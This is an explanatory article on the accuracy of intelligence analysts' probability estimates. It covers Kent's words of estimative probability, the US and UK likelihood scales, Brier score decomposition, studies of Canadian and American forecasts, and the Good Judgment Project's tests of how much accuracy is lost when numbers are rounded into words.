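# The accuracy of intelligence analysts' probability estimates and the case for using numbers

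## How do intelligence analysts state probabilities, and how is their accuracy scored?

Intelligence analysts advise political and military leaders on questions that the available evidence cannot settle, such as whether one state will attack another or whether a government will fall. Their answers are therefore estimates of probability, which analysts usually give in words such as "likely" or "almost certain" rather than in percentages. Intelligence officers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether these words convey enough, and researchers have more recently begun to measure how accurate the estimates are.

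The planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion is a standard example of how a verbal probability can be misread. In early 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%. In their written advice they gave no figure and said only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the advice, later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved an invasion, which failed. Gray came to believe that his vague language had made the blunder possible.

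The 30% figure rests on later testimony, which Friedman and colleagues take from a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. The memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara contains no percentage. In it, the Chiefs first gave a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success, then warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and only then wrote of "a fair chance of ultimate success". A hurried reader could have come away encouraged without misreading the word "fair". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* also makes clear that the Chiefs were assessing an earlier plan, with a landing at Trinidad on Cuba's south coast. The case is therefore good evidence that writer and reader understood a phrase differently, but much weaker evidence that a number would have changed Kennedy's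 decision.

### Kent's words of estimative probability

US analysts had run into the same difficulty ten years earlier. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US assessment, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had agreed the wording, soon met the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, who asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he gave his own estimate of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The vague wording had let them all approve the sentence without noticing that they disagreed.

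Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the meanings of phrases that express probability. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but soon gave this up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the phrases could not convey them. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps between impossibility and certainty. "Almost certainly not" stood for about 7%, "probably not" for 30%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probable" for 75% and "almost certain" for 93%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. Terms that an agency ties to ranges of probability are still called "words of estimative probability", Kent's name for them. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and he forbade analysts to modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility". Kent was not wholly consistent, since he listed "unlikely"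 as a synonym of "probably not" (30%) but told readers that it meant about one chance in four.

Kent and his colleagues all meant to express probabilities in words, but some of them resisted giving those words fixed numerical meanings. Kent called these colleagues "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer can communicate only a general sense in speculative matters, and they wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" for the flavour they add. One of them accused Kent of trying to give language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that the poets had a strong point, because many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chooses a term.

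Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same 1964 volume of the CIA's journal, partly supported each camp. It found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other terms. By then Kent had given up hope of an agreed vocabulary for the whole intelligence community. The Defense Intelligence Agency, however, later printed his table inside the cover of its estimates, and in 1976 it went further by trying out percentages (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

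### The current American and British scales

The United States and the United Kingdom both have official scales for stating probabilities. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive gives two sets of terms for the same seven ranges and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

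| US range | US terms | UK range | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | about 40% to below 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
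| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | about 95% to below 100% | almost certain |

The American ranges meet at their edges, so a 20% chance can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and the most important gap leaves no term for an exactly even chance. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, a phrase that Kent's rule would have forbidden. The ranges also vary in width. On the American scale, "likely" covers 25 percentage points and "almost certain" covers only four.

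Neither scale seems to have changed since publication. Later amendments to the American directive concern staff training and the office that hears complaints about analysis, and do not change the seven ranges. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the version of 2 January 2015 as current. The directive may still change, because the community's policies are under review, according to a notice on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page. As of June 2026, the UK government had listed no update to the Yardstick after 24 March 2025.

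Probability is the chance that a statement is true, while analytic confidence is how sound the basis for that estimate is. For example, Friedman and colleagues point out that most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two.

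### From single forecasts to a score

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. The failure at the Bay of Pigs did not prove the Chiefs' 30% estimate of success correct, and a victory would not have refuted it, because events with a 30% chance do happen. Kent made the same point about U-2 spy planes. If analysts wrote that Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot one down, they would still be allowing up to about a 5% chance that he would.

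A large set of forecasts can show whether an analyst's estimates are sound. Suppose she gives each of 100 unrelated events an 80% chance. If her estimates are sound, about 80 of the events should happen, and if only 60 do, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 Canadian forecasts in this way in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They observe that reviews of individual cases are unlikely to reveal a fault such as overconfidence, and that intelligence organisations seldom keep a scored record of their forecasts. Scoring requires a number for each forecast and a record of the outcome, and most agencies do not routinely produce either.

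The measure that Mandel and Barnes use, in common with much research on forecasting, is the Brier score. For each forecast, the scorer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f the stated probability and o the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately. An analyst who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

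The score also gives an analyst a reason to report the probability she believes. If she believes an event has an 80% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). If she says 60% to be cautious, or 100% to sound decisive, the expected penalty rises to 0.20. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

On its own, though, the Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of her questions. Mandel and Barnes therefore split it into parts:

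Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Outcome variance depends only on the events, so the forecaster has no control over it. If b is the share of events that happened, the variance is b × (1 − b), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them happened.

Discrimination is how well her probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. To measure it, the scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the share of events that happened in each group, and averages the squared distance between those shares and b, giving larger groups more weight. If events happen equally often whether she says 20% or 80%, her discrimination is zero. Because this term is subtracted, more discrimination means a better score.

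Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 80% of the events to which she gives an 80% probability happen. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability she states and the share of events given that probability that happen, weighted by the number of those events.

For example, suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts. She says 80% five times, and four of those events happen. She says 20% the other five times, and one happens. Half of the ten events happened, so the outcome variance is 0.25. The shares of events that happened in her two groups, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 from the overall share of 0.5, so her discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. Her calibration error is zero because those shares match the probabilities she stated. Her Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. The table shows this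 score and the scores she would have received if she had grouped the events the same way but stated different probabilities.

| Stated probabilities | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

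An analyst who says 60% and 40% here is underconfident because her probabilities are not extreme enough for the outcomes that follow, while one who says 100% and 0% is overconfident because hers are too extreme. Both separate the events as well as the first analyst, and a reader who knew their records could correct their figures to 80% and 20%. No such correction would help the analyst who always says 50%, because she is already perfectly calibrated but tells her reader nothing about which events to expect.

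In this example the Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a government might consider one worse than the other. Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence usually does more harm in intelligence work, because it gives leaders unwarranted certainty, whereas an underconfident analyst only tells them less than she knows.

Scores can also mislead when forecasters predict different kinds of events. If only one in ten events happens, a forecaster can say 10% every time and score 0.09. That is better than the 0.16 of the analyst above, even though this forecaster has not distinguished one event from another. Mandel and Barnes therefore divide discrimination by outcome variance, which gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. This share is 36% for the analyst above and zero for the forecaster of rare events.

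Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a real analyst. If five independent events each have an 80% chance, all five will happen about one time in three, and an analyst who correctly gave each an 80% chance would then look underconfident.

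## How accurate have analysts' estimates proved?

The most favourable evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes studied the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior readers across the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011 the division's 15 analysts attached numbers to their forecasts, choosing among nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. The finished reports used phrases instead, such as "very unlikely" for 1 out of 10.

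The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of these explained past or current events, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had numerical probabilities, while the rest used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to convert into numbers. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened and reached a clear answer for 1,562 forecasts. Mandel and Barnes dropped 30 forecasts that teams had made and 18 with incomplete data, and scored the remaining 1,514.

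The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%. Their Brier score was 0.074 (an outcome variance of 0.240, minus discrimination of 0.182, plus calibration error of 0.016), so the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This is roughly the chance that the analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The division scored 0.940 overall, senior analysts 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909.

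The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were about 8 percentage points less extreme than the outcomes warranted. The median shortfall was about 11 points on harder questions and 4 on easier ones, whereas people are usually most overconfident on hard questions. The shortfall was also larger on questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow more cautious as the stakes rise, because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical policymakers. The data fit this explanation, but the study could not vary the pressure on analysts to test it.

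### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

If an agency knows that its analysts are consistently underconfident, it can adjust their forecasts before it publishes them. Mandel and Barnes tried this with a formula that turns a stated probability f into a more extreme probability t:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

The formula raises the odds to the power a. When a is 1, forecasts don't change, and when a is larger, every forecast except 50% moves towards 0% or 100%. Mandel and Barnes found that 2.2 worked best for the Canadian forecasts. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives new odds of about 11 to 1, or about 92%. A forecast of 60% becomes about 71%. With this adjustment, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies (the square root of the calibration error) fell from 12.7% to 4.2%.

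The correction would improve overall accuracy less than those percentages suggest. The formula changes every 75% forecast by the same amount, so it cannot improve discrimination, and the Brier score would fall only from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes also used the same 1,514 forecasts to choose the value 2.2 and to measure the improvement, so the correction might help less with the division's future forecasts. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records. They also point out that regular readers may already have learned to adjust for the division's caution. If so, those readers would adjust forecasts that the formula had already corrected.

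A simpler version, which uses only the division's nine values, did almost as well (4.6%). But it turns every 90% forecast into 100%, a claim of certainty that neither the American nor the British official scale allows.

### Were the Canadian questions easy?

The published score leaves out many forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes checked whether this made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they included the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, giving partial credit for partial occurrences, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they treated each "could" or "might" as a 50% forecast, it was 0.097. Both scores are still good, but the second check cannot show whether the vague forecasts had any merit, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens.

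The coding of outcomes is another source of doubt. The two outside experts coded different forecasts, except for 50 that they both coded, and they disagreed on 10% of those. That is high compared with an error rate of 6%, although some of the disagreements may have concerned ambiguous cases that the main analysis excluded.

A more serious problem is that nobody else forecast the same events. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) objected to comparing the Canadian analysts with the political experts Tetlock had studied earlier, the best of whose forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Those experts had been promised anonymity and often forecast five years ahead or more, whereas the Canadians were accountable for their forecasts, 96% of which covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts were almost perfect, with individual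 Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The study's raters labelled 55% of them "harder", but they did so after the events, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain things had looked. Mandel also cautioned in *Policy Options* that the many differences between the two studies made quick explanations unreliable.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts to test whether easy questions explained the earlier results. They could code 2,013 of these, translating the analysts' words into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident. The forecasts that analysts thought nearly certain (5% or less, or 95% or more) were worse than the others at separating events that happened from those that didn't. They should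 have been better if easy questions explained the results. Forecasts among the "key judgments", the conclusions that a report puts first, were as good as those in the whole set.

This makes it unlikely that the good scores came from a mass of trivial forecasts. It does not show how hard the questions were for anyone else, which would require testing an outside forecaster or a simple statistical rule on the same events. Another weakness is that 1,609 forecasts in the larger set, or 44%, could not be coded. Forecasts too vague to score are probably of little use to policymakers.

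Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found that forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not analysts had assigned numbers to them. Accuracy fell substantially when they scored the verbal terms as readers would interpret them for themselves. The score of 0.074 therefore measures the accuracy of what the division's analysts believed, and readers who had only the words received less accurate forecasts.

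### American reports and estimates

American evidence is less favourable. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. Because the reports expressed probabilities in words, Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts who had not written them to read each report and state the probability it implied. They also posted the same questions on a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where staff use points to buy and sell shares in outcomes and the price serves as a probability. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.302 and the readers' by 0.416.

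The market had later news than the reports, since its questions were usually posted at least a month after a report appeared. Stastny and Lehner therefore asked the readers to say what each report implied given events since publication. The average miss fell only to 0.394, so later news explains little of the difference.

Both sets of forecasts overestimated the chance that events would happen. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a probability of 60% to 80%, only eight occurred. The researchers had turned loose phrases such as "widespread fighting" into precise tests, such as 100 deaths within a week, which events could more easily fail to meet. But the errors were about as large on the 28 questions that kept the reports' own vague language, so the precise tests do not seem to explain the overestimates.

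Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had largely measured the five readers' own opinions. Each reader had to give a personal forecast before interpreting the report, and these forecasts correlated strongly with the interpretations (0.52). He calculated Brier scores of 0.252 for the reports as interpreted, 0.188 for the market and 0.194 for the readers' own forecasts. The readers were about as accurate as the market without help from a crowd, and did worse only when they interpreted the reports.

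Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influences the other. To isolate the influence of readers' personal forecasts on their interpretations, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26 between different readers and 0.43 within the same reader. From this difference, they estimated that personal views explained about 12% of the variation in interpretations. They also denied that a phrase such as "fair chance" has a correct numerical value. They had scored the reports as readers understood them.

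The reply deals with much of the criticism about bias, but it also narrows the original finding. The score of 0.252, which is no better than saying 50% every time, reflects both the authors' judgments and the readers' interpretations of them. Readers often disagreed about what the authors meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. The authors may have known a good deal that their wording did not convey.

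Older American estimates show that an institution's accuracy can change quickly. Miller (2021) scored close to 200 US assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% were correct overall, but the early ones were poor. According to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, analysts classified 39% of cases correctly in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Six of the 14 statements they treated as certain in 1957–58 proved true, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s. The appendix's figures give a Brier score of about 0.38 for 1957–58 and 0.12 for the 1960s.

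Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures, most of which were predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons when it did not. He considers other explanations, but the improvement came before President Kennedy gave the subject more attention, and the new reconnaissance satellites mostly watched countries other than those on which estimates improved. Nor did analysts just become vaguer, since the share of untestable statements was slightly higher in the 1950s than later. The statistics are less solid than the count of 200 suggests. One mistaken belief about how fast nuclear weapons would spread could make an estimate wrong about many countries at once, so the 43 testable assessments from 1957–58 are far from independent.

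### Quick judgments by national security officials

The largest set of data comes from surveys of individuals. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, Norway's defence intelligence school and the Canadian Forces College. The officials came from more than 40 countries, and 73% were serving military personnel. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements were about present facts, and some were about future events.

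The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They had relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its value. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

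Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%.

Officials who answered in words were also overconfident. In four rounds of the survey, Friedman had a randomly chosen group use a seven-step verbal scale from the US National Intelligence Council instead of percentages, and they made 13,480 judgments. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote" chance were true 12% of the time. Asking for percentages therefore did not cause the officials' overconfidence.

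Brief training improved accuracy modestly. Friedman showed a randomly chosen group a description and graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took about two minutes to read. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%.

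Training that makes analysts less confident improves their calibration only if they were overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. In one task, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved after it. In the other, they said whether one city was larger than another and how sure they were. They were underconfident on this task before the course and more so afterwards. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other, which suggests that the analysts had learned to be less sure rather than to recognise when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general gain in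 skill would not easily explain opposite effects on the two tasks.

Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. By contrast, the Canadian formula raises a 75% forecast to 92%. An agency that applied the wrong correction would make its forecasts worse, and it can tell which one it needs only by scoring its own past forecasts.

### Why the results differ

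| Researchers | Judgments scored | Brier score | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes | Canadian forecasts, using analysts' own numbers | 0.074 | underconfidence |
| Miller | US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | about 0.12 | some overconfidence at the extremes |
| Stastny and Lehner | US reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.252 | predicting too many events |
| Friedman | officials' survey answers | 0.280 | overconfidence |
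| Miller | US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | about 0.38 | predicting too many events |

These scores come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the forecasters. But the gap between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials is large, and one obvious explanation is how they worked. Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, managers reviewed their forecasts, and other experts and officials usually commented on them. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions on many subjects in one sitting, and he describes the results as a measure of intuition rather than considered analysis.

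Review cannot be the whole explanation. The American reports also reflected the agreed views of experts from several agencies, and the board that Kent headed reviewed the nuclear estimates of 1957–58, yet both sets of estimates scored badly. Intelligence staff also do not seem to be better calibrated than other officials, because all 19 of Friedman's groups, including those at the Norwegian intelligence school, were overconfident.

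The choice of questions probably matters as well. Analysts writing a report have some say in what they predict, and when unsure they can write that something "might" happen, which keeps the forecast from being scored. Survey respondents have to give a probability for every statement. Difficulty may also affect whether people are overconfident or underconfident. In Kelly and Mandel's survey, the same analysts were underconfident when comparing cities, where they were right about 80% of the time, and overconfident when estimating populations.

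None of these researchers had the same analysts answer the same questions twice, first quickly and alone and then through the normal process of drafting and review. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the Canadian accuracy is due to review. Friedman notes that working in groups could reduce individual overconfidence or make it worse. It is also unclear how far one Canadian division's record applies to other agencies, or to forecasts of events several years away.

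Mandel has proposed a fairer trial for American agencies. Analysts working in the conventional way would answer the same questions as the prediction market, some using the seven official US terms for probability and others using percentages from the start. He thinks it would be easy to design, and that the main obstacle is that agencies rarely let researchers run such trials.

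## How much accuracy is lost when numbers are rounded into words?

In 2018, Friedman and colleagues took a simpler approach than the trial Mandel proposes. They rounded numerical forecasts to the values that a verbal scale would have conveyed, then measured how much worse the Brier scores became. Rounding to the official American scale made the scores only 0.7% worse on average. Rounding to vaguer language worsened them far more, and the best forecasters' scores worsened the most.

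### The Good Judgment Project

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It competed in tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. IARPA asked about events such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA wanted hard questions and regarded events with a chance below 10% or above 90% as too easy.

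The forecasters were volunteers who entered percentages on a website and could revise them until a question closed. The project regularly told them their Brier scores and ranked them on leaderboards. It randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams of about 15, and gave a random subset an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the superforecasters remained highly accurate in later years, so luck does not explain their success.

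Even forecasters who weren't superforecasters were well calibrated. Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 of their forecasts. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points and trained teams by only 0.7. But the most confident forecasts were less well calibrated. Outcomes that forecasters called 95% likely happened 90% of the time, and those they called certain happened 84% of the time.

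### How the rounding test worked

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions. These came from 1,832 people, each of whom had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. The test had three steps:

1. They calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts.
2. They divided the probability scale into bins and moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.
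3. They recalculated the scores and found the percentage change, which they call the rounding error. If a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error was 25%.

Forecasts on the same question are not independent, since one surprising election can make thousands of them wrong at once. The researchers therefore averaged each group's scores on each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample.

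They tried four sets of bins, each based on a way analysts express uncertainty. Two bins represent verbs such as "we judge" or "we assess", which tell readers only that a statement is more likely true than not. Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence. Analysts often give a confidence level when they should give a probability. For example, the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a seven-step scale of probability terms, but its key judgments used confidence levels instead. The last two sets are the seven equal bins of an earlier National Intelligence Council scale and the seven unequal bins of the current official scale.

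| Rounded to | All forecasters: mean loss | All forecasters: median loss | Superforecasters: mean loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official US scale | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bins | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

(Mellers and colleagues print 10.4% instead of 40.4%. This seems to be a misprint, because the slides in the National Academies' *Returns to Precision* also give 40.4%.)

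The loss from the official scale is small but consistent. In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), which used 764,448 forecasts, rounding to the official scale worsened the scores on 72% of the 288 questions. By comparison, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved the project's Brier scores by 6% to 11%. An agency whose analysts already used the official terms correctly would probably gain much more accuracy from training them than from switching to percentages.

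Analysts who write only "we assess" have more accuracy to gain, and they could get nearly all of it without numbers by using the seven official terms consistently. Across all forecasters, rounding to two bins reduced accuracy by 31.4%, compared with 0.7% for rounding to the official scale.

### Why the best forecasters seem to lose so much

The 562% figure is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, some of which were enormous because the original scores were close to zero. The superforecasters' overall score could not have become 562% worse. Their average score was 0.093, so a score 562% worse would be about 0.62. But rounding to two bins turns every forecast into either 25% or 75%, and the worst possible score with those forecasts is 0.5625.

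A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen with frequency p, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability of q. She scores (1 − q)² when an event happens and q² when it does not, so her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty that remains even if she states the correct frequency. The second, (q − p)², is the penalty for stating a different frequency. Rounding changes only the second term. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster that term starts at zero, so rounding can only worsen her expected score.

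| Calibrated forecast | Expected score | Rounded to | Added to score | Percentage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 75% (two bins) | 0.0225 | 9% |
| 97% | 0.029 | 75% (two bins) | 0.0484 | 166% |
| 97% | 0.029 | 92.9% (seven equal bins) | 0.0017 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 97% (official scale) | 0.0008 | 84% |

Rounding a 97% forecast to 75% adds about twice as much to the score as rounding a 60% forecast to 75%, but the percentage loss is about 18 times as large. In the last row, the percentage loss is 84%, although the score rises by less than 0.001.

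Superforecasters made many accurate forecasts near 0% or 100%, so their average losses from rounding are especially inflated. The most extreme case in the 2015 draft is for forecasts of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's closing. Rounding these to two bins made the superforecasters' scores 80,756% worse on average. The median better reflects the loss on a typical question. On the official scale, the superforecasters' median loss was 1.7%.

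A tiny change in a Brier score can still matter to a decision. A 3% risk is 30 times a 0.1% risk, and a government might accept the smaller risk but not the larger. The official scale puts 2% and 5% in the same bin, but Friedman argues in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that the difference can have major implications for policy and that forecasters can reliably tell such risks apart. He wrote the piece for the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities.

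### When rounding makes forecasts better

Rounding can help overconfident forecasters. Suppose that events to which a forecaster gives a 95% chance happen only 85% of the time. Her expected score on these forecasts is 0.1375. Rounding them to 92.9% lowers it to about 0.1337, an improvement of almost 3%, because 92.9% happens to be closer to 85%.

Of the Good Judgment Project forecasts in the 2018 study, 19% were exactly 0% or 100%, and Moore and colleagues' results suggest that many people who claimed to be certain should not have been. Rounding to the official scale moves these forecasts a few points towards 50%. In the 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues found that this improved the median score for all forecasters by 3.6% in the bottom bin and 2.6% in the top bin. Forecasts in the wide "unlikely" and "likely" bins became 2% to 3% worse. The average loss of 0.7% is therefore small partly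 because gains in some bins offset losses in others.

The gains could be much larger for people like the officials in Friedman's 2025 survey. When they gave claims a 90% chance of being true, the claims were true 57% of the time. The table applies the formula above to that one result. The calculation is not Friedman's.

| How the 90% claim is expressed | Probability scored | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
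| Seven equal bins | 92.9% | 0.374 |
| Original number | 90% | 0.354 |
| Official US scale | 87.5% | 0.338 |
| Three equal bins | 83.3% | 0.314 |
| Two equal bins | 75% | 0.278 |
| Corrected to the true frequency | 57% | 0.245 |

These officials score better with the vaguest language than with their own numbers. Rounding is still a poor remedy, because correcting their numbers would help them more, and rounding would hurt any well-calibrated colleague. It would hurt underconfident forecasters, such as the Canadian analysts, even more whenever it moved their estimates towards 50%.

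The choice of midpoints also affects the measured loss. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a mathematical paper on scoring forecasts, shows that once forecasts are in bins, the lowest possible Brier score comes from assigning each bin the frequency with which its events happened. A reader who knew an agency's record could therefore do better than by assuming the midpoint. Friedman and colleagues tried a related method, replacing each midpoint with the average of the forecasts in its bin. In the 2015 draft, this reduced the losses for most groups but did not eliminate them.

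### How many bins can forecasters use?

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely forecasters could divide the probability scale. They rounded forecasts to two equal bins, then three, and so on, and found the smallest number of bins at which the median loss of accuracy was no longer statistically significant. This threshold averaged 6.1 bins across 375 questions and was above seven for 42% of them. When they repeated the test for each person, the average superforecaster had a threshold of 11.3 bins.

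Most people's thresholds were much lower. In the 2015 draft, the average across all individuals was 3.8 bins. The test therefore does not show that a typical individual forecaster needs more than the seven bins American analysts already have.

The threshold also doesn't show that a forecaster can't make finer distinctions, because it depends on how many forecasts she has made. A small loss is hard to detect in a small sample, so the test might miss fine distinctions made by someone who answered only 30 questions. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of sample size from the benefit of experience. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because intelligence agencies produce so many judgments that small losses would become systematic. But a larger sample makes a loss easier to detect without making it any bigger.

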